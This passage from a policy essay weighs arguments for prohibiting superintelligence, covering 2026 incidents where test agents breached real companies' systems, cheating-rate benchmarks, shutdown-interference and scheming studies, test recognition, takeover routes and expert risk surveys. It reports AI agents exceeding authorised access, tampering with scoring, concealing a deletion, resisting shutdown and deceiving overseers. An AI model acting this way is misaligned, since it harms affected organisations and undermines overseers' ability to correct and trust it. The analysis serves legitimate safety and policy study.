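Until the summer of 2026, evidence about these assumptions came almost entirely from artificial experiments. That summer, agents undergoing cybersecurity tests acted in the outside world in ways their operators had not intended. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in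 which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, disclosed a similar problem. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations during 10 of 122 test runs. The incidents prompted a letter from members of Congress.

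Anthropic's rate of 6 in 141,006 runs and AISI's rate of 10 in 122 aren't comparable, because Anthropic searched a large archive of past tests, while AISI ran a single difficult challenge with internet access deliberately open and the developers' misuse filters switched off. The rate also varied widely by model. In AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Neither investigation shows how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

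AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task it had set. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone or forbidden it. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not establish when, or how far, the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

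Anthropic's prompts had wrongly stated that the agents had no internet access, and the three models involved reacted differently to signs that this was false. The oldest recognised that its target was real and continued. Another suspected that its target was real, but then convinced itself again that everything was a simulation. The newest concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after gaining access. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The details largely support that classification, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in it.

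The incidents are good evidence that safety training does not reliably keep capable agents within limits their operators leave unstated, but poor evidence that agents want to survive or escape human control. People also regained control quickly. AISI terminated all the runs within about an hour of its security alert, though it added that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on an alert human, with no technical barrier as a backup.

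The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, measures how often agents cheat on everyday tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent told to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using and didn't report it.

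| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. Still, a nearly eightyfold difference between models is too large to be noise. Cheating on this scale is evidently avoidable with current methods, since some developers have trained most of it out.

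Even a rate of 0.8% would be high for a system trusted with something irreversible. If each task carried an independent 0.8% chance of a serious violation, the chance of completing 100 tasks without one would be 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%, and for 1,000 tasks it would be about 0.03%. This is not a forecast, since most of the cheating that Gray Swan records is minor, but it shows how much lower the rate of serious violations would have to be before anyone could safely trust an AI system with something irreversible.

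OpenAI's experience in autumn 2026 is evidence both for and against the premise. In September Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The newer model behaved worse, but testing caught this and the company gave up the release because of it. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in the table, came out in November.

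The most thorough outside assessment is METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal if the risk were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

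The company's own disclosures give some reasons for doubt. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among other lapses, a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure. The second matters because developers read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing, and a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide the bad parts.

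METR's finding is more worrying than any of the incidents because it suggests that present safety depends on the models' limited ability. That protection lasts only until more capable models arrive, and capabilities are growing quickly.

### Does the evidence carry over to superintelligence?

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research company Apollo Research, replied that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen routes nobody had authorised, even though the companies have multibillion-dollar reasons to prevent it. He also said the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is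 inevitable.

Mitchell is right about the cause, but the argument for premise 2 does not depend on hostile aims. It also applies to a system that pursues an assigned task by any available means. Her objection is stronger as a point about remedies, because if the trouble comes from vague instructions and loose permissions, operators can clarify the instructions and tighten the permissions.

Experiments on shutdown partly support her. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the experiment and found that the behaviour vanished when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. This suggests confusion about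 priorities more than a wish to survive. But Palisade later found that some models interfered even when explicitly told not to, so clearer wording helps but does not always prevent interference.

A more general criticism is that researchers build scenarios in which bad behaviour is the natural next step. García Martínez illustrates loss of control for lawmakers with *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). In that study, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models a goal, often with strong encouragement to put it first, and let them discover that their overseers meant to thwart it. Several models then lied or tried to disable the oversight. The results show that the models were capable of scheming but provide very little evidence of how often they would do it.

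In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, many of them at AISI, developed the criticism by comparing research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Enthusiastic researchers had collected striking anecdotes and interpreted them generously, until closer study of film of a chimpanzee called Nim suggested that he was mostly imitating his trainers. The paper argued that the AI work had the same weaknesses: too much anecdote, too few control conditions, loose use of words such as "wants", and no clear theory of what would count as scheming.

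These are good standards, and some newer work meets them better. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with comparison groups, on 20,111 agents. When agents first saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with nothing to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Most published cheating rates come from tests of single agents, so they could understate how often agents cheat in large teams. AISI's incident answers the criticism differently, because AISI had not designed its artificial hacking exercise to provoke deception and did not expect any.

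The most hopeful objection is that alignment improves along with capability. More capable models better understand what people mean, and at some companies newer models have behaved better. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and its successor in 4.1%. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Lower rates also may not mean less harm. The Decoder reports that AISI has warned that even a constant cheating rate could become more dangerous, because more capable models may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect.

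Some of the improvement may also come from models recognising tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line to identify the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut this to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line cut cheating only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, test results will become less informative as models get better at recognising tests.

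A clean result should reassure people more when the test is more likely to catch concealed problems. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would expose such a goal nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the chance from 20% to about 2%. If it would expose the goal only half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 11%. If a model with a hidden goal can always recognise the test and behave well, a pass leaves the chance at 20%.

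Investigators can sometimes find a concealed goal by other means. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it was the only one that could converse with the model but not examine its internal numbers or training data. This is progress, and it suggests that outside inspectors need far more access than ordinary customers get. But the model was not trying to outwit the investigators. A superintelligence might try, and it would be more intelligent than they are.

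Developers may also use AI to do alignment research, which could help alignment methods keep up with capabilities because AI labour could speed up both. Barrett and colleagues call the plan questionable unless it also gives human decision-makers the understanding they need. If people can't check whether a safety method designed by an AI works, they have to assume the AI is aligned in order to conclude that it is.

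### Impossible, unsolved, or imperfect but improving

"Developers could not control it" can mean at least three things, and campaigners don't always distinguish them. ControlAI's statement that no method exists to control superintelligence describes the present state of knowledge. García Martínez's claim that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably" sounds permanent, though she goes on to advocate prohibiting it for "the foreseeable future".

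The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has given evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, has long argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, gives a mathematical argument for this view. Suppose a perfect checker could tell, for any program, whether running it would harm people. For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P and, if P ever finishes, does something harmful. Using the checker on the new program would then show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

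The proof is sound, but it rules out only a general method that works for every possible program. Developers would need to verify only the system they intend to run. Similarly, no general method can detect fatal bugs in every possible program, yet engineers can prove that a particular program is free of certain bugs if they design it with verification in mind. Today's neural networks are very hard to verify in this way, which is a serious practical obstacle but doesn't make control impossible.

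If control were impossible, the appropriate policy would be a permanent prohibition like the one Senator Sanders announced. Research on aligning superintelligence would have little point, except perhaps to persuade doubters, and a ban meant to last only until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe would in practice be permanent.

If control is merely unsolved, a conditional prohibition or a pause makes more sense, together with heavy spending on research that might allow the restriction to be lifted. The Future of Life Institute's proposal has this form. Its weakness is that someone would have to specify what evidence of control is enough to lift the restriction. Behavioural tests alone would not be enough, because a system with concealed goals might pass them.

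If control is imperfect but improving, the evidence supports rules that make progress faster and less dependent on developers' choices, such as testing by outsiders with deep access, compulsory incident reports, security standards for test environments and a power to delay release. AISI has already decided to restrict internet access in its tests and to monitor agents in real time. Such rules would be meant to produce decisions like OpenAI's to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company was applying its own standards and could have relaxed them.

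Developers' control of current models is best described as imperfect but improving, though some of the apparent improvement may come from models recognizing when they are being tested. Controlling superintelligence is better described as an unsolved problem, because nobody has demonstrated a method that would work on a system much more capable than its overseers. Experiments with weaker overseers suggest that the problem gets harder as the capability gap grows.

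## The premise that losing control could end in human extinction

Lawmakers have often heard this premise as a comparison with other disasters. In January 2026, according to Hansard (2026), the UK Parliament's official record, Lord Goldsmith read peers a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". A former defence secretary also compares superintelligence to nuclear war in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell recalls the head of an AI company telling him that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate.

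These comparisons imply very different amounts of damage. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 killed about 30 people within months and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes, yet the plant's last reactor kept running until 2000. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the continent took generations to recover. A full-scale nuclear war could kill far more people than either, but some people would probably survive. None of the three is an example of what the premise describes, a disaster from which nobody could ever recover.

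In a Lords debate on 29 January, Lord Hunt used a more exact phrase, quoting AISI's description of the worst case as "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems" (Hansard, 2026). This describes a permanent loss of control but doesn't mention extinction.

### Extinction, disempowerment and disaster

People who talk about AI "doom" may have any of several outcomes in mind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. For policy, the useful distinctions are these:

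- **Extinction:** everyone dies.
- **Permanent disempowerment:** people survive, perhaps in comfort, but can never regain control over their future.
- **Recoverable disaster:** millions or even billions may die, but the survivors can rebuild and change the rules.

The case for MIRI's draft treaty rests mainly on whether humanity could recover from a catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that humanity would probably survive AI-assisted war, terrorism or mass unemployment, even on an unprecedented scale. They consider AI that could permanently disempower humanity a greater danger, and think extinction would plausibly follow.

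Permanence matters because it rules out learning from the accident. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and later planes are safer. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, asked senators how people could keep power "forever" over entities more powerful than themselves. If the chance of losing control were 1% a year and never fell, the chance of avoiding it for a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 90% for a century but only 37% for a thousand years. A low annual risk is therefore not enough unless it keeps falling.

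### Why advocates expect the worst

Advocates often use a chess analogy. A beginner facing a grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Similarly, they argue, people can expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how it would win.

The chess analogy assumes that both sides start with equal pieces. Almost anyone can beat a grandmaster who has only a king, and a newly built superintelligence would have no army, land or factories, only whatever people had connected it to. The analogy makes it plausible that humanity would lose a contest on roughly equal terms, but it doesn't explain how the system would get to equal terms.

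The next step is that a system could destroy people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. The engineer has nothing against ants, but it's "too bad for the ants". The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks only an evil machine could be dangerous. It is a weaker argument for extinction, because ants as a whole have survived many dams. An indifferent system would kill everyone only if its projects used up or ruined the things people need to survive almost everywhere on Earth.

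Scher and colleagues also suggest that AIs might kill people deliberately, to prevent them from building a competing AI. But a system able to kill everyone could probably also stop people from building AI while leaving them alive. Whether it would spare them depends on its goals, which nobody can predict.

Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a hostile superintelligence to gorillas trying to control humans. Gorillas are endangered, mostly as a side effect of people pursuing other goals, and their survival now depends on human decisions. Because gorillas still exist, the comparison supports a prediction of permanent disempowerment better than one of extinction.

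### The RAND study

In 2025 RAND, an American research institute, published a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical at the outset. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

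The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even using every nuclear weapon in existence would most likely leave survivors. They also concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move to places that remained habitable, but that a deliberate effort to heat the Earth much further could in principle cause it. The team considered engineered disease a plausible extinction threat, but a very difficult one to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

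None of these scenarios could happen by accident, according to Vermeer. An AI would need to do four things:

1. adopt extinction as an objective;
2. gain control of the physical systems that create the threat;
3. persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. keep operating after the society that supported it had collapsed.

The team thought an AI would need all four to succeed, and that someone could plausibly build one that had them, perhaps unintentionally.

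This is useful evidence against the idea that extinction would be easy to cause. It doesn't set an upper limit on the danger, because the team studied three known threats, while the advocates' argument is partly about methods nobody has thought of. The first condition also excludes the case Hawking described, in which people die because of a project that has nothing to do with them.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that once people have lost control they will probably not get it back, so an AI would have no need to hurry. Much of the difficulty that Vermeer describes comes from having to act secretly, or before people can organise a defence, and an AI that already governed the world would not have to do either.

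That is right only if the loss of control is worldwide and lasting, which is the hardest part to establish. Extinction would then no longer be a separate engineering problem and would depend mostly on the system's goals. If people have lost control of only some systems, or only for a time, the obstacles Vermeer lists remain.

### The gradual route

People could also lose control without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, pay for work accounts for about 60% of national income, and consumer spending for about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. This dependence protects even people who never try to influence institutions openly by voting, boycotting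 or protesting.

AI could end the dependence of companies and governments on people. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that let AI make them faster. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can give their people less attention. If AI also replaced police officers and soldiers, nobody would be left to refuse an order.

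In the milder version of losing control, people grow richer while their influence shrinks, and their growing wealth makes the loss of influence hard to notice. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

The obvious remedies may replace one problem with another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could eat, but they would rely for their living on a state that no longer needed them.

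Baroness Kidron made a version of this argument in the debate where Lord Goldsmith spoke. She warned that Britain risked becoming dependent on foreign technology long before any dramatic accident. She argued that AI would escape control because people had designed systems in which "no one is responsible", not because it had suddenly become clever.

The gradual route poses different policy problems from a sudden takeover. Every AI system involved might do exactly what its owner asked, so alignment as developers usually understand it would not be enough. There might be no particular moment to use an off switch. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that the danger has no single agent or defining event, so much of the work of managing it falls to those who decide how society uses AI and whether people can still meet their needs. Kulveit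 and colleagues propose measuring human influence, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and strengthening that influence where it is weak. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Prohibiting superintelligence might not help much if AI only slightly better than people at most jobs is enough to start the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies argue about new technology, organise against it and sometimes reverse course, and Jedlička finds it implausible that they would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would weaken the opposition.

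Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But people can resist and still lose, and the major social conflict Jedlička expects would bring its own dangers. People have a lot of leverage if they resist while the state still needs their taxes and military service. The argument for permanence is strongest for a later stage, when AI has also taken over the security forces, and no country is close to that.

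### Objections to the sudden route

A common objection is that intelligence alone does not give anyone physical power. Fearon develops this objection in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). No amount of intelligence will let a system travel faster than light, or predict the coin toss a general privately uses to choose where to attack. Turning a brilliant design into a working weapon also takes thousands of decisions by people who want different things, and Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could get around this.

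Rendall and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, break into important systems, or persuade people to act for it, in which case it would not need hands of its own. For the same reason, they reject the idea that someone could just unplug it.

Fearon's limits make an instant takeover by a newly built system much less likely, because the system would depend on power stations and chip factories that people run. They offer less protection once businesses and armies have connected AI to their equipment and let it give orders, because it would already have much of the physical power it needed. Fearon was also writing about whether a country with advanced AI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, not about AI systems that threaten security on their own, on which he says he has no considered views.

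Other sceptics expect early damage to provoke a response long before anything irreversible happens. The incidents of summer 2026 support them to some extent, since AISI tightened its testing rules and members of Congress demanded answers. The executive who told Russell he hoped for another Chernobyl was counting on the same kind of response. This works for systems that fail visibly while still weak, which may well be the first to cause serious harm, but not for a capable system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. Rendall and colleagues add that a long run without disaster can make people complacent, as they believe has happened with nuclear weapons.

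Fearon also objects to how some people argue about advanced AI. He compares their discussions to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, one person worries that AI could take over a country's nuclear command system, and another proposes disconnecting the system from outside networks. The first then replies that perhaps the AI could brainwash the staff or the country's leaders. If the AI may have any power that physics allows, no defence is good enough, and Fearon says the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary. He thinks it more productive to ask what a superintelligence could not do.

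Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Nobody could have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

They are right about probability, but this doesn't solve Fearon's practical problem. A minister with a fixed budget has to choose between measures, and she can't do that if nobody can describe the danger. A partial solution is to follow the example of early quarantine. The port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began isolating travellers from plague areas in 1377, five centuries before anyone identified the bacterium. The authorities didn't need to know how plague worked, only that it travelled with people and goods. Similarly, governments can restrict what almost any dangerous AI would need, such as control over physical equipment or the ability to run where nobody can shut it down,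 without guessing its plan. But Ragusa had already experienced plague, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence, so nobody can check whether the restrictions would hold.

### Does the case need extinction?

Much of the case for regulation would hold even without the premise that losing control could end in human extinction. In the debate on 29 January, Lord Strasburger said that even a 1% risk would be "unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry". Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell proposes requiring developers to prove, before releasing a system, that the risk of losing control is below a strict limit. Russell's benchmark is the one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown that people accept from a nuclear plant. By that standard, a one-in-10,000 annual chance of an AI disaster as bad as Chernobyl would be a hundred times too high, even though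 such a disaster would fall far short of extinction.

Nuclear regulators license reactors rather than forbid them. Under the same approach, AI developers would have to prove that a system is safe enough to license. This would amount to a prohibition only if no developer could supply the proof, and at present none can for superintelligence. Nuclear engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI system's goals.

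The possibility of extinction supports stronger measures than licensing because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits or correct the mistake. It also gives rival countries the same interest in stopping, since none of them would gain from winning the race to superintelligence. But Vermeer, who thinks extinction is possible, still opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about the benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, improve disease monitoring and pay for safety research, all of which help even if AI never becomes a threat. The RAND study did not test that judgement, which depends on how much risk people will accept for a given benefit.

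Some advocates insist on using the word "extinction". ControlAI says it briefs lawmakers on extinction risks "without mincing words", and Lord Fairfax, whom it helped to prepare for the January debate he opened, asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity". Advocates use the word partly because they believe the threat is real. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told US senators that extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, but added that the systems of the time posed no existential threat. Advocates also want extinction risk to take priority over other questions about AI. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one of Kulveit's co-authors objects to survey questions about adapting to AI that take humanity's continued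 existence for granted.

A legislator who finds talk of extinction implausible may dismiss the rest of the case with it. Scher and colleagues note that people could support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the misuse of powerful AI. Permanent human disempowerment would be a stronger reason than either. Like extinction, it would leave no chance to try again, but it doesn't require an AI to kill everyone or to want anyone dead.

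## Expert warnings and probability estimates as grounds for acting

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens with the claim that "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies" have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The implied argument is that most legislators cannot judge neural networks themselves, but many people who can are alarmed, so legislators should act.

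Ministers routinely defer to experts. A health minister who approves a vaccine relies on specialists who have checked the trial data, and other specialists can check it again. Nobody can run a trial of superintelligence, so the experts' judgement has to serve as much of the evidence. This makes it important to know exactly what the experts agreed to and how they arrived at their probability estimates.

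### What a signature commits someone to

ControlAI is paraphrasing the one-sentence statement that Lord Goldsmith read to peers, whose signers agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May, lists among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have since won Nobel Prizes. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

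The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that contains no probability, date or policy. Its stated aim was to open up discussion of dangers that people found difficult to raise. A researcher who puts the danger at one in a thousand and wants more safety funding could honestly sign it, and so could one who wants a worldwide ban. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it and went on building more capable models, which the statement does not rule out.

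The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025, commits its signers to much more by calling for a prohibition that stays in place until there is scientific consensus and public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Hardin's launch announcement names none of the three chief executives who had signed in 2023. The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures, but most of these are evidence of public support rather than expert opinion.

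The 2025 text leaves open who would decide that scientists agree, and how governments would enforce the prohibition until then. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the text an "unequivocal call for a global ban", which is hard to reconcile with Russell's denial that it is a ban in the usual sense. Mowshowitz argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that people need not ask for any particular short-term policy to agree that superintelligence should not be built under present conditions.

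A legislator can therefore cite the 2023 list as evidence that eminent people take the risk seriously, but not as evidence that they support a prohibition. At the 2025 launch, Max Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it". Many do, but surveys of the wider field are more mixed. In a large 2023 survey, 35% of AI researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks, and someone who favours slowing down may not favour a ban.

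### The surveys

Many of the percentages people cite still come from the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 15% (2,778 people) took part. All of them answered a question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, and nearly all then answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

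| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because of human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if AI that outperforms humans at every task exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

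The estimate in the third row should not be higher than the one in the first. Losing control is only one way AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

The gap between median and mean comes from a minority of very high answers. If ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median is 5%, their mean is 16.3%, and four of the ten see at least a 10% chance of disaster. A campaigner and a sceptic could each cite an accurate figure that supports their case. At the other end of the real distribution, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that a quarter of respondents to the previous survey gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance.

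A very high answer affects the median no more than a moderately high one. The mean gives every respondent equal weight, which suits a minister who doesn't know whom to believe, but a few extreme answers can change it a lot.

These figures all cover other outcomes besides extinction. Scher and colleagues tell policymakers that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction, and their sources include this survey. But the survey's questions also covered permanent disempowerment, or any outcome a respondent considered as bad as extinction. The survey's lead researcher concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

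Critics have also attacked the survey's premises. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that some questions assume AI will eventually be able to do every possible task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part in the survey and regretted it, complains of "baseless speculation" about extinction without a specified mechanism.

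There is less reason to suspect that mostly worried people replied. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the sample was not skewed towards worried people, but it also means that some of the answers behind the headline figure came from people who had barely considered the subject.

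Selection matters much more in smaller groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked nearly the same question of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on AI existential risk, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked specialists whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale where 5 means strong agreement. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers averaged above 3. Safety researchers may know more about the danger, but people who already feared it were also more likely to choose that career.

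In a newer survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed replies from 4,260 researchers, about 4% of those they had invited in the summer of 2024. When asked to name the one thing that most worried them, 11% named malicious use, the most common answer, while 3% named existential risk and another 4% alignment or control. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology. But a person can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The result shows that extinction is not the field's main worry, but not how likely researchers think it is.

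*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large exercise in estimating these probabilities, held in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 participants gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. "Catastrophe" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so the estimate is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

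The panel also gave each of 24 risks a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with pragmatic precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all 24 catastrophes would be less than 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. The risks overlap heavily, so the combined risk is lower than this calculation implies. Still, experts assessing a long list of dangers may give each one a modest probability without noticing how large the combined risk is.

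### Figures attributed to individuals

Journalists and campaigners often quote a person's "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven estimates, from 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy and over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky down to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun. The list draws on other collections, including Wikipedia's and PauseAI's, and comes with a warning that people define doom differently.

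Several of the eleven estimates are for outcomes broader than extinction. Amodei's 10–25%, as Scher and colleagues quote it, is the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Bengio's 20%, from 2023, is the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". The safety researcher Paul Christiano's 46%, also from 2023, is the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

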